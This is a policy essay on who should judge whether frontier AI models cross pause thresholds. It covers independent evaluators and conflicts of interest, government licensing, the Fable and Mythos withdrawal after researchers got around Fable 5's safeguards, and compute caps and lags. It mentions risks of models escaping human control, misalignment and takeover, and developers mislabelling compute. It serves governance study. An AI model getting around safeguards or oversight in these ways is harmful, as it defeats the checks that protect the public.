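Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, predicts that evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate if they sit in its office, study the same data and have the same skills as its staff, but earn a fifth as much. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Matching those salaries would take money from funders who are also invested in the company. Karpf also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, who are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison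 is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

METR had disclaimed part of the role years earlier. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it was "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was the science of evaluation, and it wanted to build methods that governments, developers and other outside groups could use. That answers the charge that METR oversold itself, but it doesn't support Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

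Nine days after Gyges, Ajeya Cotra raised a different doubt in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), writing in a personal capacity although she works at METR. Cotra thinks outside groups can play a valuable role in verifying and auditing, but worries that people discuss these roles as if the science were more advanced than it is. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. If that is right, even a perfectly independent METR would have trouble ruling soundly on the hardest thresholds.

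METR's work since then offers evidence to both critics and defenders. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. They reported that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. By November, Anthropic's declared right to redact covered only non-public information, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to report this, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

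METR has published a conclusion that Anthropic had reason to dislike. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator that was simply captured would be unlikely to write that. But the finding was only advisory, and METR's staff may find it harder to be frank in a ruling that halts the work of friends at the company.

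Rules on conflicts of interest could deal with some of this. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independent work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes gaps in the standard. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It is lenient about family ties, and it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a case the standard could allow, in which a founder gives his sister his shares in an AI company, then uses money from their father's charity to set up an organisation to evaluate that company. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

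Better drafting could close most of those gaps, but the problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is harder to fix. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to please the developer, even if none of its staff own shares in the company or have friends there. A field experiment on pollution in India shows how strong that kind of incentive can be and what happens when someone removes it.

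### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit regular audits by private environmental auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could punish violations and even close a plant. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

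The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules. They picked the auditor for each of those plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians then returned to a random sample of plants, without warning the auditors, to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The remaining 240 plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

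Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements put the share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down whatever figure would pass.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules in the same period also reported more truthfully when the plant was not their client, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

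The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they could not measure how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. Their results do show that a private auditor can do the job well, and that who hires the auditor matters a great deal.

### Choosing and paying an evaluator

The incentive can be put in a formula. Let V be the value of an evaluator's future work with a developer, in money or in access. Suppose the evaluator has a chance p of getting that work if it clears the model and a lower chance q if it rules against it. An unfavourable ruling then costs the evaluator (p − q)V. Now suppose that someone re-checks a share d of all clearances and catches any that are false, and that the evaluator loses L each time. It pays to be honest when

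dL > (p − q)V.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an evaluator could get future work worth $5 million from a developer, and that an unfavourable ruling cuts the chance of getting it from 90% to 50%. The ruling then costs the evaluator an expected $2 million. If inspectors re-check one clearance in five, the penalty for a false clearance has to exceed $10 million to outweigh that loss, and few nonprofits could pay that much. If someone other than the developer assigns evaluators, the ruling doesn't affect the evaluator's chance of future work, so even a small penalty is enough.

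The first rule, then, is that the developer should not choose its own evaluator. A public authority could assign one at random from a list of qualified organisations. This would be harder than in Gujarat, which had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke, because very few organisations can judge whether a model automates AI research. With only three or four on the list, rotating them on a fixed schedule may be the best option, though each would know that it would meet the same developer again. Rotation would still help, because the developer could not make an evaluator's next assignment depend on its last ruling.

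Paying the evaluator is the easier problem. Developers can fund the evaluator through a levy, provided that they cannot change the levy in response to a finding and that the evaluator's fee is fixed in advance. Hassabis's proposed body would do fairly well on payment, since no single company could switch to another evaluator. It might still be too lenient toward the industry as a whole. Newman and colleagues argue that cross-industry initiatives are not necessarily independent when the leading developers provide nearly all their funding. A compulsory levy would weaken that objection more than voluntary contributions would.

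An evaluator's access needs the same protection as its funding. METR takes no fee that Anthropic could withhold, so for METR, V is largely the prospect of being given access again. A developer that could end an evaluator's access only for a stated cause, and only with a third party's agreement, would lose most of that leverage. Banning evaluators from taking a job with the developer for a year or two after an evaluation would address Karpf's revolving door, but it would also make the work less attractive to the few people who can do it, unless the levy paid for much better salaries.

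Repeat measurements are the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. There, a second team could return to the same chimney and compare its reading with the first. When two evaluators disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold for automated research, there may be no correct measurement to settle the question, and a wrong clearance may go undiscovered for years. A second evaluator could at least repeat a sample of the tests and look for signs that the first had been careless. Paying evaluators for accuracy will have to wait until the science that Cotra finds missing is further along.

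The Gujarat auditors also had a regulator's backing. They did not shut down any plants themselves, and the plants probably cut their pollution because honest reports now reached an authority that could punish them. This supports Karpf's complaint about findings that carry no penalty. A purely private version of the scheme would also be hard to sustain, because someone has to collect the levy, assign the evaluators and stop developers from dismissing them, and a developer can withdraw from any private body that tries. The White House accord does none of this, and each company that signed it will choose its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did before the reform.

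## The view that a government body should decide

If the state alone can collect a levy, assign evaluators and stop a developer from dismissing them, it could also decide whether a pause threshold has been crossed. Supporters point out that METR has no mandate from voters, has little access to intelligence on who might misuse a model, and cannot make a developer obey.

Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed means weighing a chance of mass casualties against the benefits of a new model. Most of the people exposed to that risk have no say in what a company or a nonprofit decides. A legislature can decide how much risk to accept for those benefits, and voters can replace the legislators. OpenAI accepts this principle in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". *Democratic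 Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews that blueprint provision by provision.

Secret information matters because a model's danger depends partly on what attackers can already do, and intelligence agencies know more about that than any private evaluator. The blueprint lists classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise in weapons of mass destruction among the things no company can replicate. Khan agrees that these are real assets but notes that the government cannot yet easily use them to test models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Its staff would need clearances, and intelligence agencies would need a way to share what they know with them.

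The most obvious advantage of a government body is legal force, since a developer cannot opt out of a statute as it can from a contract or a standards body.

### Amodei's proposals, from release to training

In March 2025 Anthropic thought mandatory testing was premature. It told the US government that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them emerged, but that the government first needed the capacity to gather and weigh that evidence (Anthropic, 2025). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Amodei argued that such evidence had emerged, most clearly in the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

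Amodei wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release if it judged from the tests that the risk was unacceptable. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, the proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

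The details are in the *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would test its own models and regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. A government agency would read all this and look for one of four violations:

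1. The developer did not complete or publish the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, which legislators could combine. One would require the agency to ask a court for each remedy, and another would give developers a fast appeal. A third, called "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk.

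Under that last option, the evaluator or the developer itself would decide whether a model is too dangerous, and the government would only enforce that decision. If the agency had classified evidence that a hostile group could exploit the model, but neither the evaluator's nor the developer's report found a significant risk, the agency could not act. This protection against political abuse therefore removes one of the main reasons for involving the government. Anthropic partly addresses the problem by saying that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluation itself.

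The framework does not quantify "significant risk" either. It is unclear whether a finding like the one on Claude Opus 4, that a crossing could not be ruled out, would count as the fourth violation. Because that violation concerns models "as deployed", the agency would often act after release, whereas aviation regulators certify a new aircraft design before it carries passengers.

By the end of November, Amodei wanted the government's power to extend to earlier stages of development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains what he calls an early outline of legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would do the testing. The government could block internal training and use, as well as commercial release, if they posed "an unacceptable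 risk to the public". Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

A qualified agency would also apply capability thresholds and could stop a developer whose model reached one without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, though he also wants a waiting period before new models help build their successors. Parekh (2026) observes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that these powers together come close to a licence to train. Of the developers' proposals, this one fits a pause commitment best, because such commitments often cover training, while Hassabis's standards body would mainly control release.

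In the passage on blocking, Amodei does not specify how likely or severe a harm must be to count as unacceptable, which official would rule, whether training could continue during a review, or who should win when the evidence is inconclusive, a situation developers already report. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still wants the government to have the power, despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. A good process cannot remove judgement from such a ruling, but it can show who made the judgement and on what grounds, and give the developer something specific to contest.

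### OpenAI's version, without the power to block

OpenAI's blueprint would also require the most capable models to go through a government evaluation by CAISI before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would assess what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

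OpenAI writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI, but under its blueprint each company would still decide whether to release its own models. In effect, the blueprint combines self-assessment with a compulsory public review. Khan calls the arrangement close to "advisory" and compares it to a well-funded government team of testers attached to a disclosure rule. She grants that it avoids placing a single government censor between a company and its customers. She thinks disclosure, with liability for severe harm, is workable for most risks, but considers it the weakest point in the design for catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo a biological attack.

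The deadline makes this worse. Suppose CAISI can finish ten evaluations in a year and developers submit fifteen models. Five are then released without a completed evaluation, and a developer can improve its chances of avoiding one by submitting at a busy time. If an unfinished review instead blocked release indefinitely, an understaffed agency could halt the industry by accident. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which would at least give the agency more time to finish.

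Parekh notes that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay on the same day as Amodei's November proposals. The essay called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people and gave the government no role in enforcing them.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The US government has already forced a leading developer to withdraw its models, though under a law that Congress wrote for exports.

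On 21 May 2026 Trump rejected a draft order on frontier AI hours before he was to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The weaker version he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

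The order thus authorizes a government official to set a capability threshold, but only for cyberattacks, and it requires nothing of a developer whose model crosses it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a developer could decline to take part.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models with safeguards. The company considered the models too dangerous for the general public without safeguards because of their hacking skills. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) recounts what followed. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.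 Jassy did so that day and added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government gave no earlier warning and set a 90-minute deadline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

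The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic described it as minor and common to other companies' models. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A group of cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026).

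On 26 June a second letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports, and the models returned on 1 July.

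The episode supports the claim about force. The government had two models offline about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, which no private evaluator could have done. But Anthropic already agreed that the underlying model had dangerous abilities, and the dispute was over whether Fable's safeguards contained them, so the government did not rule on a capability threshold.

### Criteria, reasons and appeal

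Anthropic had no published standard to meet, and the classified benchmarks were not due until August. The letter cited an export rule about use by foreign military intelligence, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The rule names particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

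The government did not publish its reasons or the letter at the time. Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it four days later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI, which is part of the same department, was responsible for that assessment. S&P Global (2026) also reports him saying that such a letter, unlike an export licence application, did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

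Anthropic got its models back by negotiating for about two and a half weeks. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers, and the government lifted the order a week later. This argument is serious. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export, and to a pending bill that would give the department the power it seemed to assume it already had.

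Without criteria or reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a false alarm or a sensible precaution, and other developers could learn little from it about what to change. On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's request in November for a defined process seems to be a response to the June order.

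*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. Conner had made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited for approval before a broad release in July. Conner thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. Kessler lent the argument some support when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route. In August the administration was keeping the rules for that route private.

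The description fits how developers now have to behave, although two cases are weak evidence of a system and OpenAI did agree to the request. If anything, "licensing" is too favorable a term, since applicants under an ordinary licensing scheme know what they must show and how to appeal. Another Just Security article on the executive order argued that a mandatory permit scheme would need an existing statute or a new law, and the order invoked no such statute. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that a government unwilling to write broader safety rules may be left with only private orders to single companies.

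### Capacity, secrecy and capture

Khan estimates from a House draft bill that CAISI would get roughly $100 million a year. She expects staff to be a bigger constraint than computing power, because most of the experts work for the developers at salaries the government cannot match. Those the government does hire may later return to the developers.

In reply to the capacity objection, she says there are only about five frontier developers. Governments usually rely on private assessors when they have too much work to do themselves, and with so few companies, direct government assessment might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. This argument is persuasive for public releases but less so for Amodei's November plan, under which the government would also have to consider training runs and internal use, and so make many more rulings.

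Secrecy is easier to justify than the June episode suggests, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But secrecy also hides favouritism. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refusing the other, or holding back one company's model while clearing a rival's.

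The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the threshold, the decision procedure and a redacted statement of reasons. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI*, proposes independent assessment and published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Conner would add compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a power for Congress to overturn a restriction. Courts already handle classified evidence, so secrecy is not a good reason to deny a developer an appeal.

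In December Axios reported that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. In AI policy, critics often use it to accuse leading developers of wanting rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Anthropic could pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up could.

Anthropic's June framework deals with part of this by exempting companies below its revenue and spending limits. A growing company would still face the full cost as it became a serious competitor, a problem that Khan also sees in OpenAI's blueprint. Amodei's other positions fit the charge less well. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and as saying that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits.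 A company seeking rules that suit it would probably ask for the opposite on both. OpenAI's blueprint asks for federal law to override state laws on the same risks, though it too rejects blanket protection from liability.

The more worrying form of capture is industry influence over the measurements. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its tests for AI self-improvement with the developers, using data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines that benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, and that a neutral law based on industry's benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. She would let the companies contribute expertise, but the public body would publish the methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over them.

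Sacks's objection applies to the present arrangement too. A company that negotiates privately with officials, under criteria its smaller rivals may never see, has at least as much opportunity to win favours as it would under a published rule that allowed appeals.

Replacing that arrangement takes an Act of Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, and Parekh writes that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president whose administration wants only light regulation. To stop another model without a new law, the government would probably have to rely again on the contested reading of export law it used in June.

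## The view that a fixed rule should replace anyone's judgement

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that changing who judges a dangerous model solves little. Developers, private evaluators and government agencies would all face the same difficulty, because there is no agreed method for showing that a model is safe. The post appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes ways of "pacing" it, or deliberately slowing it.

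A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must make a convincing safety case before it deploys a model. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns. Westover would rather slow every American developer now, under a rule that doesn't depend on auditors' judgement.

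### Why a better judge might not help

Westover starts from the claim that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. A weak model is easy to clear because it can't cause a catastrophe, but for a strong one the company has to argue that the model could cause a catastrophe and won't.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a current example of such an argument. Part of it deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current ones. Two of them make the problem "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely". There is no formula for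 working out whether these add up to "very unlikely", which depends on how much the four overlap.

Westover also argues that when an argument is confusing and experts dispute it, the side with more at stake will tend to win the close cases, and expects that to be the side that wants to continue. Companies would then keep taking the same risks, but with an auditor's approval.

That last step is a political forecast, and the opposite could happen. If a developer must prove safety and nobody knows how, a strict auditor would stop everything. Westover lists this as a lesser worry, because a very long pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic had doubts about Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI had doubts about Astra, and both companies erred on the side of caution but still released the models. In Westover's favour, nobody can check a safety case by measuring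 again, as technicians did in Gujarat.

Westover thinks that even a test that always showed whether deploying a model would cause direct harm would leave other problems unsolved. Thieves could steal a model that the company had decided not to deploy, or the methods for building it. A company that plans to stop at the threshold may also be less able to stop than it thinks. Rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now, and accepts what it loses by doing so, shows that it is serious. If bad test results can block a model, developers also have a reason to run fewer tests.

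The point about theft applies mainly to schemes that cover only deployment. The risk assessments that Amodei proposed in November start at training and also cover security. His outline does less to address the braking problem, because the rule still takes effect only when a threshold is close.

Westover's remaining complaint is about favouritism. If auditors decide complicated cases without settled principles, legislators will struggle to define a good case, and a regulator could treat two companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. A fixed rule makes this easier to spot, because anyone can see when an official has exempted one company from a 60-day wait but not another.

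### Caps, waiting periods and freezes

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that asking for it is much easier than defending any of the flawed mechanisms proposed. The AI Futures Project's mechanism is at least specific enough to criticise.

One fixed rule would cap the share of computing power, or compute, that a company uses for research to make its models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for this research and 19% to serve customers. Under their scheme, the research share might fall to 19% and the custom share might rise to 51%, with more compute for safety work as well.

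A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough sense of what a cap would do. It makes software progress proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human and AI, and C is the compute available for research. Suppose the company in the example had to cut its research share from 64% to 15%, with its total compute and its labour unchanged. C would fall to 23% of its old level and progress to about 52% of its old speed. The true effect would probably be larger, because AI researchers run on the same capped compute. If all labour fell in the same proportion, progress would drop to 23% of its old speed. Growth in the company's total compute would offset some of this.

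Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the formula to reinterpret METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. After accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic would have had reason to give its researchers, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If so, a limit on research compute would address more of what caused the speed-up than METR's estimate implies.

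*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In its simple theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. But the model rules out a runaway in which AI keeps improving its own software without more chips. If such a runaway is possible, a cap on compute would delay progress less than the model implies in the situation that most worries the cap's supporters.

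A second option is a waiting period, or "lag", before a new model may help build the next one. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, Westover suggests six months, and *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests nine. During the lag, the company can keep training and testing the new model, but its researchers have to work with an older one.

A freeze does the same thing with a fixed limit. Under Westover's version, nobody could use a model made after January 2026 for AI research. Researchers would keep the same model until someone changed the rule, instead of getting a better one every few months as they would under a lag.

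In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and a co-author rate caps as about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research at once, while a lag or freeze has more of its effect later. They say this ranking could well change, and recommend pushing for whichever option is clearly more feasible.

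### How much time the rules would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated how long several of these measures would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and the second is a later AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. For the cap, the project instead estimated the delay to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement.

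| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
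| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The figures for waiting periods and the postponed run are medians, and Lifland stresses that those for the 60-to-90-day wait come from very wide distributions. He also calls it generous to assume this wait would cover every small improvement. Amodei's version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could presumably use a series of minor upgrades without waiting. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure a rough estimate. All these forecasts come from people who want AI development to slow down, and they depend on a model of how AI speeds up AI research that nobody has been able to test against the event itself.

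The comparison within the table is more useful than any single number. The last row models a delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November, and Lifland thinks its estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Postponing one large training run for six weeks achieves little if researchers spend those weeks finding improvements to put into it. A 14-day wait before every new model achieves more. The six-week delay isn't a fixed rule either, since CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

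Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

### What an outsider would still have to certify

A cap depends on accurate accounts of how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the figures. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not classed as capabilities research.

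Sorting the jobs takes judgement. Any work that makes models more capable counts towards the cap, even if it also makes them safer, and according to the proposal a crisp definition is hard to give. On the website that sets out the scheme in full, Dean and Larsen concede that the basic method would not work against a company determined to cheat. Two of their main worries are that a company could run research on outside machines or mislabel it. They think further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

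Lifland and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of the sorting. They would require a company to spend, for example, at least 70% of its compute on running models for customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. The company would have to publish all code and results from the safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then check whether the company had published a project instead of deciding whether it was really about safety. A company would be reluctant to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety research because its rivals could read it.

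Waiting periods also need companies to account for how they use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could otherwise run its newest model on machines that nobody monitors.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers send an auditor a "hash", a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. They could then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Counting the days requires no judgement, but someone still has to decide which models must wait, because the rule covers a family of models only if one of them is "substantially more capable" than the last model to finish its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty, and the auditor could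 release a model early in an emergency.

Someone must therefore still decide whether a threshold has been crossed, but the question is narrower. It should be easier to answer than the original, because comparing two models on the same tests is simpler than predicting whether one of them could cause a catastrophe, although the tests also have errors. A mistake would also do less harm, since a false alarm delays a model by weeks instead of stopping it indefinitely. Legislators could remove the need for a comparison by making every new version wait, but this would also delay harmless fixes.

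Even a freeze by date, which looks like the simplest rule, would require the auditor to decide when an old model becomes a new one, because a developer could keep improving a model that it first trained before the cut-off.

### The case for judging risk anyway

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking the internal use of new models over moving compute from one purpose to another. According to elifland and romeo, he discusses this mostly as part of a regime based on risk assessment. He and the AI Futures Project agree on more than the argument over caps suggests, because a waiting period also blocks internal use. But a waiting period ends on a set date, whereas a regime like Hubinger's keeps the block in place until the company shows that the risk is acceptable.

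The AI Futures Project itself gives some of the best reasons for the second approach. In August, Lifland and colleagues said their best guess at the ideal regime was a maximum level of risk, enforced by third-party assessors. They gave the example of a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which would compound to about 11% over a year. Under such a limit, a company would gain from switching to a safer method even if that method were ten times less efficient, and could move faster when it had a strong safety case. A fixed cap provides neither incentive because it treats careful and careless companies alike. But Lifland and colleagues thought the risk-limit regime would take longer to prepare and would be more exposed to a malicious or incompetent government, because risk assessment is subjective.

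Westover accepts much of this. The fixed rules are a stopgap while researchers develop a science of risk assessment, and Westover thinks the AI security incidents of 2026 are enough evidence to start slowing down before that science exists. This is reasonable if researchers develop it before the delays imposed by the rules run out. If they don't, Hubinger's approach is better, because a company that must show acceptable risk stays blocked until it does, while a 90-day wait ends after 90 days whatever the test results.

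Fixed rules also stop some safe work and allow some dangerous work. A safety project that also makes models more capable uses up part of the cap, while a company could stay within its cap, train a model that helps people make biological weapons, and sell it the same day. Caps, lags and freezes on AI research substitute for a ruling on automated AI research. They do very little about biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger depends mostly on who can use the model, so someone would still have to decide whether a model had crossed those thresholds.

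Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether capabilities research is the right thing to cut. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers and using it early for safety research lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested, which also cuts capabilities research, lowers it by less than one further percentage point. Larsen and Dean's example would instead give most of the freed compute to customers. However, Gan's model limits how long any new capability may be delayed, so it is of little use for judging a pause of several years. Its results also depend on how much each unit of safety research reduces the risk.

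A one-year delay could also let China catch up, since Westover thinks the United States leads by several months. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing.

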